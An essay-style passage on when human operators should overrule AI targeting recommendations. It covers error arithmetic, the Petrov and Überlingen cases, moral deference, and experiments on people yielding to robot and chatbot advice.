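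Out of 2,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and 1,900 are right. The operator refuses 60 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones. The 40 wrong recommendations accepted and the 95 right ones refused make 135 errors, which raises the error rate from 5 per cent to 6.75 per cent. Only 60 of the operator's 155 refusals, or about 39 per cent, are correct.

The operator in this example has some skill, since an objection is twelve times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. But right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so h would have to be more than nineteen times f for review to reduce errors. A more reliable machine is harder for an operator to improve on. If the machine were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, h would have to be more than ninety-nine times f.

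However, some errors are worse than others. Suppose following a wrong recommendation is ten times as bad as refusing a right one, because it kills people who should have lived, whereas a needless refusal loses an opportunity that will probably come again. If a needless refusal counts as 1 unit of harm, the average harm per recommendation is 0.05 × 10, or 0.50, without review and 0.02 × 10 + 0.0475 × 1, or about 0.25, with it. The operator therefore halves the harm despite making more errors than the machine would alone.

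An operator who is more suspicious in general refuses more recommendations of both kinds, so h and f both rise. A more skilled operator is better at telling the two kinds apart, so h rises relative to f. The table compares these two operators, assuming the same machine and the same costs.

| Reviewer | Hit rate (h) | False-override rate (f) | Errors per 2,000 recommendations | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
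| Nobody | – | – | 100 | 0.50 |
| Operator in the example | 60% | 5% | 135 | 0.25 |
| More suspicious operator | 80% | 20% | 400 | 0.29 |
| More skilled operator | 80% | 4% | 96 | 0.14 |

The suspicious operator and the skilled operator stop the same number of wrong strikes, but the suspicious one makes about four times as many errors overall. Only the skilled operator makes fewer errors than the machine alone. This comparison doesn't show whether training can produce such an operator.

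The same reasoning gives a rule for a single decision. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, given everything the operator knows, and let following a wrong recommendation be k times as costly as refusing a right one. The operator should refuse if kp is greater than 1 − p, or in other words if:

p > 1/(1 + k)

If following a wrong recommendation is as bad as refusing a right one, the operator should refuse only if the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If following a wrong one is 10 times as bad (k = 10), a probability of just over 9 per cent that it is wrong is enough to justify refusing. An operator whose objections are right 39 per cent of the time should therefore act on them in the second case but not in the first.

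If the program recommends holding fire and the operator wants to shoot, a needless override is the error that kills, so k is one tenth. The operator should then overrule the program only if it is more than 91 per cent likely to be wrong. An operator should generally need much less confidence to spare people against a machine's advice than to kill them against it.

### Petrov and Überlingen

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported these as a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the warnings to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

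In interviews years later, Petrov said he doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed no sign of an attack. He also said that he had not been certain. His objection was mainly factual and rested on evidence that the satellite system had not taken into account. Since a wrong warning could have led to nuclear war, refusing to endorse it was reasonable even with considerable doubt. It would have been reasonable even if the missiles had turned out to be real, because the quality of a decision depends on what the person knew at the time.

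On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and coordinates with their systems, so that one plane climbs while the other descends. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone and had noticed the danger late, told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, but they kept following the controller. The cargo plane's system instructed its crew to descend, and they did. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

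Germany's air accident investigators listed the Russian crew's continued descent among the immediate causes, along with the controller's failure to notice the danger in time. They also found that the international rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew's mistake was understandable.

Petrov compared a machine's warning with other evidence, whereas the Russian crew had to choose between a machine and a human authority. The controller did not know what the system had told either crew to do, and the Russian crew had no independent reason to think the system was wrong. Van den Hoven's argument applies to them almost perfectly. They also had reason to comply because the system's instructions were coordinated. Climbing was safe because the other plane had been told to descend, so ignoring the instruction to climb made the other crew's correct response dangerous.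 An operator who overrules one part of a coordinated system must consider what everyone else will do.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often people are right to overrule machines, because successful refusals like Petrov's make better stories. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma mention the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerised safety system. They add that there is little research on patients harmed because a doctor overruled a correct AI decision.

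Distrust can also become a habit. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, gave massive overdoses to six patients. One of its operators testified that it displayed many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, which was usually right, but it meant she failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient.

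### What counts as a wrong recommendation?

The arithmetic assumes that everyone agrees on which recommendations are wrong. This is reasonable for Petrov's alarm, because whether there were missiles was a matter of fact, and for the prohibition objection, because the rule on surrender is settled.

It is less reasonable for the weighing objection. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 recommended strikes would each kill two bystanders and four junior fighters. The commander considers them proportionate, but the operator considers them wrong and refuses them all. The commander would count 100 needless refusals, while the operator would count 100 hits and consider the program less reliable than the commander thinks. More data about the strikes won't settle which of them is right. Choosing k raises a similar problem, because saying that one error is ten times as bad as another is also a moral judgement.

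Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma find the same difficulty in medicine. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, which might cause bleeding. The doctor would rather monitor the patient without treatment, but the clot might then do harm. Each option is cautious about a different danger. They conclude that some disagreements between doctors and programs are inevitable, because there may be no objective baseline for acceptable risk.

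Their example also shows that an operator may have more options than accepting or refusing a recommendation. The doctor could choose a short course of blood thinners, repeat a test, or ask the patient which risk worries them more. The doctor could also ask a colleague, although that takes time and may only add a third opinion. In the command post, the operator could ask for another camera angle or wait until the bystanders have left. When a delay would do little harm, such options are often better than deferring or overruling.

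Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma also point out that a doctor and a program may agree and both be wrong. An operator who shares the program's error won't object to it, however carefully they review the recommendation.

### Deferring on a moral question

Philosophers use "moral deference" to mean accepting a moral claim on someone else's word, without seeing the reasons for it. An operator might accept every fact about the strike on the truck but be unsure whether two bystanders are too many. Should the operator accept the program's recommendation as the answer?

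Many philosophers find deferring about morality more troubling than deferring about facts. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but comes to believe that it is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Hills accepts that Eleanor might know this, but thinks she lacks moral understanding because she can't work out the conclusion from the reasons for it. Similarly, an operator who spares surrendering men only because a program recommends it may not know what to do when the program gives no recommendation.

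David Enoch defends moral deference in a 2014 paper, arguing that people who are unsure what is right should try to reduce their risk of doing wrong, and that deferring to a more reliable judge can be the best way to do this. The argument is especially strong when other people bear the consequences. The men in the truck gain nothing from an operator's moral understanding if it leads the operator to kill them wrongly.

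Kuflik suggests a different reason to keep some decisions, which is that part of their value lies in making them oneself. He thinks it is inappropriate to hand over choosing a gift for a friend or solving the daily crossword, even to a more reliable machine. This reason doesn't transfer easily to a strike, where getting the right answer matters far more than the operator's personal involvement. If operators should decide for themselves whom to kill, the reason is more likely that someone must be able to answer for the killing.

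Enoch's argument also requires a way to tell who is more reliable. People can check a program's factual record by counting how many of the men it identified were really fighters. Any similar test of moral judgements relies on someone's moral views. *Limitations of Computational Morality* warns that programs that give moral advice usually don't state their ethical assumptions. It cites research that found a utilitarian tendency in the answers of more recent ChatGPT models, which could influence users without their noticing.

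*The Deception of Certainty* argues that a patient can ask a doctor to justify a recommendation and judge whether the reasons are plausible, but can't do this with an opaque program. Robert Sparrow goes further in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), arguing that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* takes Sparrow's argument seriously but rejects his conclusion that people shouldn't follow moral advice from AI apps.

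An operator can take advice without deferring to it. A program might point out that a school is about to close for the day and leave the operator to judge how much this matters. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider the risk that machines that give moral advice will deskill their users, but argue that the advice can improve people morally under the right conditions. An operator who comes to understand the reason for a refusal no longer has to accept it on trust.

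Deference is easiest to defend when the machine recommends restraint based on a settled rule. An operator who isn't sure whether surrendering fighters keep their protection should accept a program's warning that they do, since any military lawyer could confirm it and holding fire is usually the less harmful mistake. Deference is much harder to defend when the program recommends a strike that the operator believes would kill too many bystanders. A commander chose the program's limit of two bystanders, so the operator should ask the commander to justify it, and hold fire in the meantime if waiting endangers nobody.

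## Do people hold to their moral judgement when a machine disagrees?

Knowing when to refuse is little use to operators who drop their objections as soon as the machine contradicts them. Psychologists have tested how firmly people hold to a judgement by giving them advice that conflicts with it. In some experiments the advice was about a fact on which a decision to kill depended, while in others the facts were fixed and the advice was about what was right. People might resist one kind of advice and yield to the other, so evidence about one doesn't show how they respond to the other.

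### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 university students flew simulated drone missions with a robot partner. Each of the 12 missions began with eight aerial photographs of buildings, each shown for about two thirds of a second. A tick on a photograph meant enemies and a tilde meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. The robot gave its own view, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

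The robot disagreed with the participant on half of the missions, in a fixed order and regardless of who was right, so its view was worthless. It had warned participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. The researchers tried to make participants take the task seriously by showing them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that never firing would not protect the innocent, because any enemies left alive would kill civilians.

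When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications. In 61.9 per cent of these cases, their decision about the missile went against their first identification. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their answer. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance, when the robot disagreed, so they would have been more accurate if they had ignored it.

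A second experiment, with 423 American adults online, produced even more reversals. Participants reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications and 66.7 per cent of their decisions to kill when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The experiment compared a humanoid robot that gestured and made facial expressions, a talking machine, and a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. Participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications with the humanoid and 65.1 per cent with the text box. A targeting aid that shows only text might therefore be nearly as influential as one with a face.

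Participants were more likely to keep their answer after the robot disagreed if they had been confident in it. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who gave way. The second experiment gave almost the same figures. Participants were also less likely to give way if their first answer had been right. But the robot's comments, though random, affected confidence too. Participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident if the robot had agreed and eight or nine points less confident if it had disagreed. A machine may therefore change the confidence that an operator relies on to decide when to overrule it.

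In both experiments, participants were more reluctant to reverse an identification if they had first judged the target to be friendly. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Operators should have this reluctance, since killing on a machine's word requires stronger grounds than sparing someone. But participants' first judgement affected reversals far less than the robot's disagreement did.

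### Was it unreasonable to give way?

The participants had some excuse. They had only glimpsed the photographs, and nobody told them after a mission whether they or the robot had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and people who believe their partner is better at a task should give its opinion some weight.

The frequent disagreement was only weak evidence that the robot was unreliable. If a participant were right 72 per cent of the time and a robot 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, they would disagree on about four missions out of 12. The random robot disagreed on six, and few people would notice the difference in so short a series. With feedback, participants might have realised much sooner that the robot was unreliable. Real operators may not get reliable feedback either. Holbrook and colleagues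 mention the practice of assuming that people killed in a strike were fighters unless someone proves otherwise, which would hide a targeting program's mistakes.

One safeguard the study suggests is to make people deliberate before they receive a machine's advice. But its own participants had already answered, with as much time as they wanted, before the robot gave its view. Committing to an answer first is evidently not enough, at least when people are unsure of it.

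The participants deferred to the robot on a factual question, which symbol they had seen. Their instructions already told them to kill enemies and spare civilians, so they could agree with the robot without abandoning a moral principle. The result still matters for moral overrides, because an operator who stops believing that the people below are civilians no longer has a reason to object to the strike. But it doesn't show what the operator would do if the machine classified them as civilians and still recommended killing them. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military target identification, and that researchers should repeat the work with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

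### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

An experiment with military cadets comes closer to testing moral judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 cadets in the United States who each spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. It was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

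The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to decide who would die. They had five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, killing about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, killing about 4 million. Each cadet chose an option and then read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. After choosing again, they read the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, and chose a third time.

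The advice contained no new facts about the war, so a cadet who changed their answer was weighing the same deaths differently, not correcting a mistake about how many people would die. An operator does the same when they accept a program's estimate that two bystanders would die but change their mind about whether two is too many.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (about 48 per cent) changed their answer. They included 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human. The median answer moved one step towards sacrificing civilians on the five-point scale. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Every cadet who moved this time, including a few who had not moved before, chose an option that protected civilians more.

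Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer at first, 16 went back to their original one. Among all the cadets, about two thirds finished with their original answer, about a third with one that protected civilians more, and only one with an answer that protected civilians less.

### Did the cadets recover their own views?

Tossell and colleagues describe the return as a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after briefly going along with an adviser. But the cadets moved back after another recommendation from the same adviser, and a cadet with no convictions who agreed with whatever they had read last would have done the same. The return therefore doesn't establish the more reassuring explanation, that the cadets had kept their convictions and needed only a reminder.

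These explanations are hard to distinguish because all the cadets read the recommendation to minimise total deaths first. If half had read the recommendations in the opposite order, the researchers could have seen whether advice to protect civilians influenced cadets more than advice to reduce the death toll. About a third of the cadets favoured protecting civilians more at the end than at the start, which suggests that the second recommendation had its own influence. It may also have made some cadets feel free to state a view that they had softened at first.

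The experiment also lacked a group that answered three times without any advice. Some people change their answer when asked the same question again, perhaps because they take the repetition as a hint that they were wrong. This could explain part of the 48 per cent, but is unlikely to explain all of it, since changes unrelated to the advice would not have gone almost entirely in its direction.

The cadets' written explanations show little conscious obedience. No more than 8 per cent at either stage said they were simply following the adviser. Some took part of the advice and rejected the rest. One cadet chose "the next best option" because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Others rejected the advice entirely, arguing that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not.

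The cadets' explanations also changed with the advice. Among those with the robot, the share who appealed to reducing total deaths fell from 49 per cent after the first recommendation to 22 per cent after the second, while the share who appealed to protecting civilians rose from 34 to 59 per cent. The cadets may have found these reasons convincing when they read the advice, or they may have chosen first and looked for reasons afterwards.

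They were still students, with an average age of 19.2, although their education included training in ethical decision-making. Officers who have commanded in war might hold to their views more firmly, but they might also have learned to accept recommendations from staff more readily, so experience might not help.

### Moral advice from a chatbot

Other researchers have used the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In the switch version, pulling a switch would divert the tram onto a track where it would kill one person instead. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would pull the switch but wouldn't push the stranger. Those who refuse to push often feel that it is wrong to use someone in this way, however many lives it saves. An operator with a prohibition objection similarly refuses to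 attack surrendering men, whatever the military gain.

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) describe asking ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after the chatbot's release. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, which gave them advice on both sides to use in an experiment. They showed each participant one of these answers before asking for a judgement on one version of the trolley problem. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

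The advice shifted judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. The same researchers ran the bridge version again in May 2023 with 1,269 people, and *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports the results. This time, half of the participants saw the recommendation without the argument for it. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

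| Experiment | Named source | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with argument | Moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| 2022, with argument | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| 2023, with argument | Moral adviser | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| 2023, with argument | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| 2023, without argument | Moral adviser | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
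| 2023, without argument | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

These effects are large, but the way the researchers selected participants may exaggerate them. They analysed only people who could correctly say afterwards what the advice had been and who had given it, which left 767 of the 1,851 recruits in the first experiment. People who hardly read the advice could not have been moved by it, so the figures apply only to attentive readers. Neither experiment included a group without advice, so we cannot tell how much each recommendation changed people's judgements.

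*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared people in Japan who received advice with people who received none. Of the 111 who received none, 50.5 per cent approved of pulling the switch in the trolley problem and 22.5 per cent approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge. Another 1,814 people each answered one of four questions, two of them about the trolley problem, after reading advice that Ikeda attributed to ChatGPT or an expert. The advice influenced judgements about pulling the switch but had no significant effect on judgements about pushing the stranger.

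Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not overcome people's strong negative feelings about pushing someone to their death. If so, people would hold most firmly to the prohibitions they feel most strongly about. But Ikeda kept all participants in the analysis, however carefully they had read the advice, and this alone would make its effect look smaller. The other study also used participants from a different country and different texts. The group without advice answered a separate survey some weeks earlier. The two sets of results do not establish whether advice can often overturn a moral prohibition.

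The studies do agree about the switch case. Ikeda's participants who received no advice were almost evenly divided on it, and advice from either source affected people's judgements. The weighing objection in the command post is probably more like the switch case than the bridge case, because reasonable people disagree about how many bystanders are too many.

### Being persuaded and giving way

An operator who is persuaded by a good argument for a strike is still exercising their own judgement, because they could have refused and decided not to. The experiments are worrying only if people follow the machine's advice without considering the reasons for it.

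Participants who saw no argument followed the advice just as often as those who saw one, even though people rated advice with an argument as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice gives people an easy way out of a painful choice, and that people justify the choice to themselves later. In support, they point out that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than did people who followed the same advice from a moral adviser. They think people rated ChatGPT's advice higher to compensate for its lack of moral authority.

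Many participants in the 2022 experiment must have been mistaken about how the advice affected them. Eighty per cent said that they would have made the same judgement without it, though only 67 per cent thought that the other participants would have. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so if participants had known what they would have decided without it, those advised to push and those advised not to would have reported similar judgements. Instead, their reports differed in line with the advice. Perhaps some participants deferred on purpose, which David Enoch would allow when a person is unsure what is right, but then they should have known that they were deferring.

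Operators can't correct for a machine's influence if they aren't aware of it, so asking them whether they judged independently is a poor way to find out.

### Effects that last for weeks

People in those experiments read a single piece of advice, whereas two studies from 2026 let people talk to a chatbot. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued for the choice with the best overall outcome. The first study followed 124 people who judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

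In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act led to a better outcome overall, and in the other ten a similar act did not. Someone who rejects the harm in both kinds of dilemma is following a rule against it, while someone who accepts it only when it leads to a better outcome is judging by outcomes. The researchers could measure each tendency separately by comparing answers across the two kinds.

Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their tendency to follow rules and by 0.98 in their tendency to follow outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. The researchers conclude that people had internalised the arguments. People could also have remembered their decisions in the same 20 dilemmas and repeated them to be consistent.

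A second study by Lyu and colleagues, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on following rules, and people who talked to the outcome-based one scored 0.67 higher on following outcomes. Everyone thought about the dilemmas, so that alone can't explain the differences. The study therefore gives better evidence than the cadet experiment did that advice can change how people weigh harms. The stronger tendency to follow rules was also associated with less support for new policies on matters the chatbot hadn't been designed to discuss, such as compulsory vaccination and government surveillance.

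*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used less dramatic cases, such as a manager who promotes a poorly performing relative. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed half of the cases with a chatbot that tried to shift their rating and the other half with one that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

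When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of the cases that people discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

The persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation for the result. The neutral cases alone could not have ruled it out, because they mixed high and low ratings, whose opposite drifts would have cancelled out in the average. People found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they were unaware of the manipulation. This is weak evidence, since people can like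 someone they know is trying to persuade them.

The effects in the 2026 studies may have lasted because nobody in them heard a chatbot argue the other side. The cadets did receive opposing advice, and they quickly returned to their original answers. Moral influence that would otherwise last may therefore be easy to reverse with opposing advice. An operator who works with the same targeting aid every day is more like the people in the 2026 studies, unless colleagues or instructors regularly argue against its recommendations.

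Ordinary chatbots are less consistent than the ones that Lyu and colleagues built. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four language models often changed their verdicts on moral conflicts when the story was told from a different point of view. The verdicts changed most when the researchers varied how they asked for a judgement, for example whether the verdict or the explanation came first. When people follow such a verdict, their judgement may therefore depend on how the question was phrased.

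### Do people yield to machines or to any adviser?

Machines and people have had similar influence on moral questions in studies that compared them. Ikeda found this in Japan, and the cadets changed their minds about as often in response to the robot as to the human. In the bridge experiments, the difference between ChatGPT and the moral adviser was not statistically significant, although it came close to significance in 2022. The moral adviser had the larger effect in all three comparisons in the table, so people may discount a machine's moral advice slightly.

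The cadet experiment was too small to rule out a considerable difference between the two advisers. The human group had only 21 cadets, and a rough calculation from the counts gives a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way. Tossell and colleagues announce a test of whether the advisers were equivalent, but they report only that they found no significant difference, which does not show equivalence.

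The chatbot experiments test how people respond to an adviser's label more than how they respond to different advisers. In those by Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT also wrote the advice attributed to a "moral adviser". The chatbot experiments show that people don't resist a text just because they know a machine wrote it, but not that a human adviser writing in their own words would be as persuasive or give the same recommendation. The drone experiments and the two studies from 2026 had no human adviser, so they can't show that people trust machines more than they would trust a person.

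People may also accept a machine's facts because they think it knows better, but its moral verdicts because they doubt themselves. In the drone experiments, participants who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers. In Ikeda's study, which asked mostly about morality and preferences, general trust in AI made no difference. Participants who worried about making wrong decisions were more likely to change their answers, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or an expert. This personality measure explained only a small part of who changed, so the proposed difference between facts and morals is only a hypothesis.

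If people yield to any adviser, replacing the machine with a human colleague would not solve the problem. Machines can still make it worse. Krügel and colleagues point out that machines make advice available everywhere. A human adviser with a bad principle influences only the few people who consult them, whereas a targeting program that follows the same principle can influence every operator in an army.

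### Distrusting a good machine

Operators can also hold to their judgement too firmly. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust or discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularised the term in a 2015 paper. They found that people who had seen a statistical model make errors became less willing to rely on its forecasts, and often preferred a less accurate human forecaster. People seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

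The evidence is mixed on how common this is. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Experience may therefore make an operator less likely to follow a machine's advice, whether that advice is good or bad.

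Algorithm aversion and the drone experiments are compatible, because Dietvorst and his colleagues let people see the model's errors, while Holbrook and colleagues never told participants who had been right. The same person might trust a robot too much before seeing it fail and too little afterwards. This would be a serious problem in a command post, where one well-known mistake could lead operators to reject many sound warnings.

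Unjustified distrust is harder to find in the moral experiments. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another wrote that the robot was useful for intelligence but not for advice. Some cadets with a human adviser were also critical, and one called theirs an idiot. As a group, however, the cadets with the robot changed their minds as often as the others, so what people say about a machine's morals is a poor guide to whether its advice will influence them. Ikeda did find one case in which an expert's advice to take 90,000 yen now instead of 100,000 yen in a year influenced people's choices but the same advice from ChatGPT did not.

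Researchers can call distrust unjustified only if they know the advice was good. The drone task had right answers, so a participant who kept a wrong answer when the robot happened to be correct overrode it needlessly. The war dilemma and the trolley problem have no agreed answers, so a cadet who ignored the robot may have been stubborn or right. An experiment on unjustified moral distrust would need a case with a settled answer, such as one in which a machine correctly warns an operator not to attack people who have surrendered.

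## What must the operator understand about the situation?

The participants in the drone experiments had little evidence of their own with which to challenge the robot's assessment. An operator who understands the situation better has more grounds for objecting. Sterz and colleagues call this understanding epistemic access, and in the targeting-aid case it covers four things.

The operator must know the facts of the scene, such as who is near the truck and what they are doing. They must also know what the program measured and what it left out. Its estimate of two bystanders might count only people visible from the air and miss a family in the house behind the truck. They should know how the program tends to fail, for example by mistaking a man for his brother when he has borrowed his brother's phone. Finally, they must recognise the moral considerations these facts raise, such as the rule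 on surrender.

An operator with a clear picture of the scene needs little else to object that the men are surrendering. An objection to how harms and benefits were weighed also depends on how far the operator can trust the program's estimates. Knowing the program's weaknesses helps mainly by showing the operator where to look. Nobody can check everything, but an operator who knows that the program ignores people indoors can use the available time to check the house.

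### Three levels of awareness

Researchers who study pilots and other operators call this kind of understanding situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. An operator who fails at any of these levels can miss a moral reason.

An operator reading the probability on the screen may not perceive that the men have raised their hands. Another may see the hands but misunderstand the gesture, thinking the men are waving to a driver. A third may see correctly that the road is empty but not foresee that the truck will reach a queue outside a bakery before the missile lands. The first two operators miss a prohibition objection, and the third misses a weighing objection.

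Endsley's second level of situation awareness concerns what things mean for the operator's goals. An operator whose only goal is to hit fighters may see their raised hands and conclude, correctly, that the men have stopped moving and are easier to hit. This operator could get full marks on a common test of situation awareness, which freezes a simulation and asks people what is where and what will happen next. Situation awareness therefore provides the facts for a moral judgement, but the operator still has to see why those facts matter morally.

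### When more help means less understanding

Machines can do some of this perceiving and understanding for the operator. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much a machine takes over. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates the term with alarms. An alarm that identifies the problem has a higher degree of automation than one that only signals a problem, and an alarm that also advises the operator what to do has a higher degree still.

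In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They calculated how closely the degree of automation was related to people's performance and situation awareness, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.51 for performance while the automation worked, so more automation generally helped. It was −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness. The harm seemed most likely when machines went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

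An operator in the command post who has only a map marking the truck must work out what the men are doing before deciding anything. If a program recommends striking the truck, the operator can skip that step and might not notice that the men are surrendering.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The result for situation awareness was only just statistically significant, and individual experiments gave conflicting results. The experiments on failure also tested people who had lost the machine's help completely, whereas the operator in the command post has to notice that a working machine is wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies by reasonable criteria, but doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces.

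Automation can also improve situation awareness by delivering information, such as warnings of threats, early enough for operators to take it into account. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, reports a general's claim that AI cut the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

### Mental load and time pressure

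Giving operators only one task may not prevent them from trusting a machine wrongly. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when other tasks competed for an operator's attention, but a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, summarised in Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), found automation bias in people with a single task too. Mental load mattered more than the number of tasks, and people were more likely to trust a machine wrongly if its output was hard to check. An operator with nothing else to do may still approve the strike unchecked if checking it means comparing five databases.

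Time pressure has a similar effect, but its timing matters. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues that separately limited how long people could study a problem before seeing an AI's suggestion and how long they had to decide afterwards. People with less time to decide stayed closer to the suggestion, while those with more time to study the problem beforehand trusted their own judgement more. The effects were weaker in tasks that required more logical reasoning, such as spatial puzzles.

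This may help explain why answering first did so little to protect participants in the drone experiments, who had only glimpsed the photographs. A minute with the video before the recommendation appears may therefore help an operator more than a minute's pause after it.

### Do explanations help?

A common proposal is to have programs explain their recommendations. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies of automation bias, with 19,774 participants, and focused particularly on whether explanations reduce it. They conclude that explanations may make people more willing to accept a system, but often don't make people's decisions more accurate or protect them from wrong advice.

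In one study, radiologists examined mammograms with an AI system that highlighted the areas on which it based its suggestion. The highlighting improved their accuracy when the suggestion was right, but led them to diagnose disease too often when it was wrong. They probably concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image. In other studies, complex explanations increased people's mental load, and very simple ones left them the most vulnerable to wrong advice. Offering several kinds of explanation didn't significantly help people detect errors.

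An explanation can also omit the facts behind a moral objection, even if it is perfectly honest, because it covers only what the program took into account. The targeting aid might explain its 90 per cent probability by showing that a phone in the truck has called a known commander and that the truck has taken a route fighters often use. Both facts may be true, and the operator may find them convincing. But if the program never checked whether the men were surrendering, its explanation will leave out any sign that they were, such as raised hands.

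Explanations can help people reject wrong advice if they make the advice easier to check. In experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a program that sometimes made mistakes. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made the program's answer easier to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. A useful explanation for the operator might therefore link to the video in which the program identified the men, give the age of the phone data, and list what the program didn't check.

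Another approach is to make people think before they can accept advice. Romeo and Conti report that Buçinca and colleagues tried three ways: giving advice only on request, making people answer first and making them wait for the advice. People followed wrong advice less often with these methods than when they simply received an explanation. The drone experiments don't contradict this result, because they had no group that heard from the robot first, and such a group might have given way even more often.

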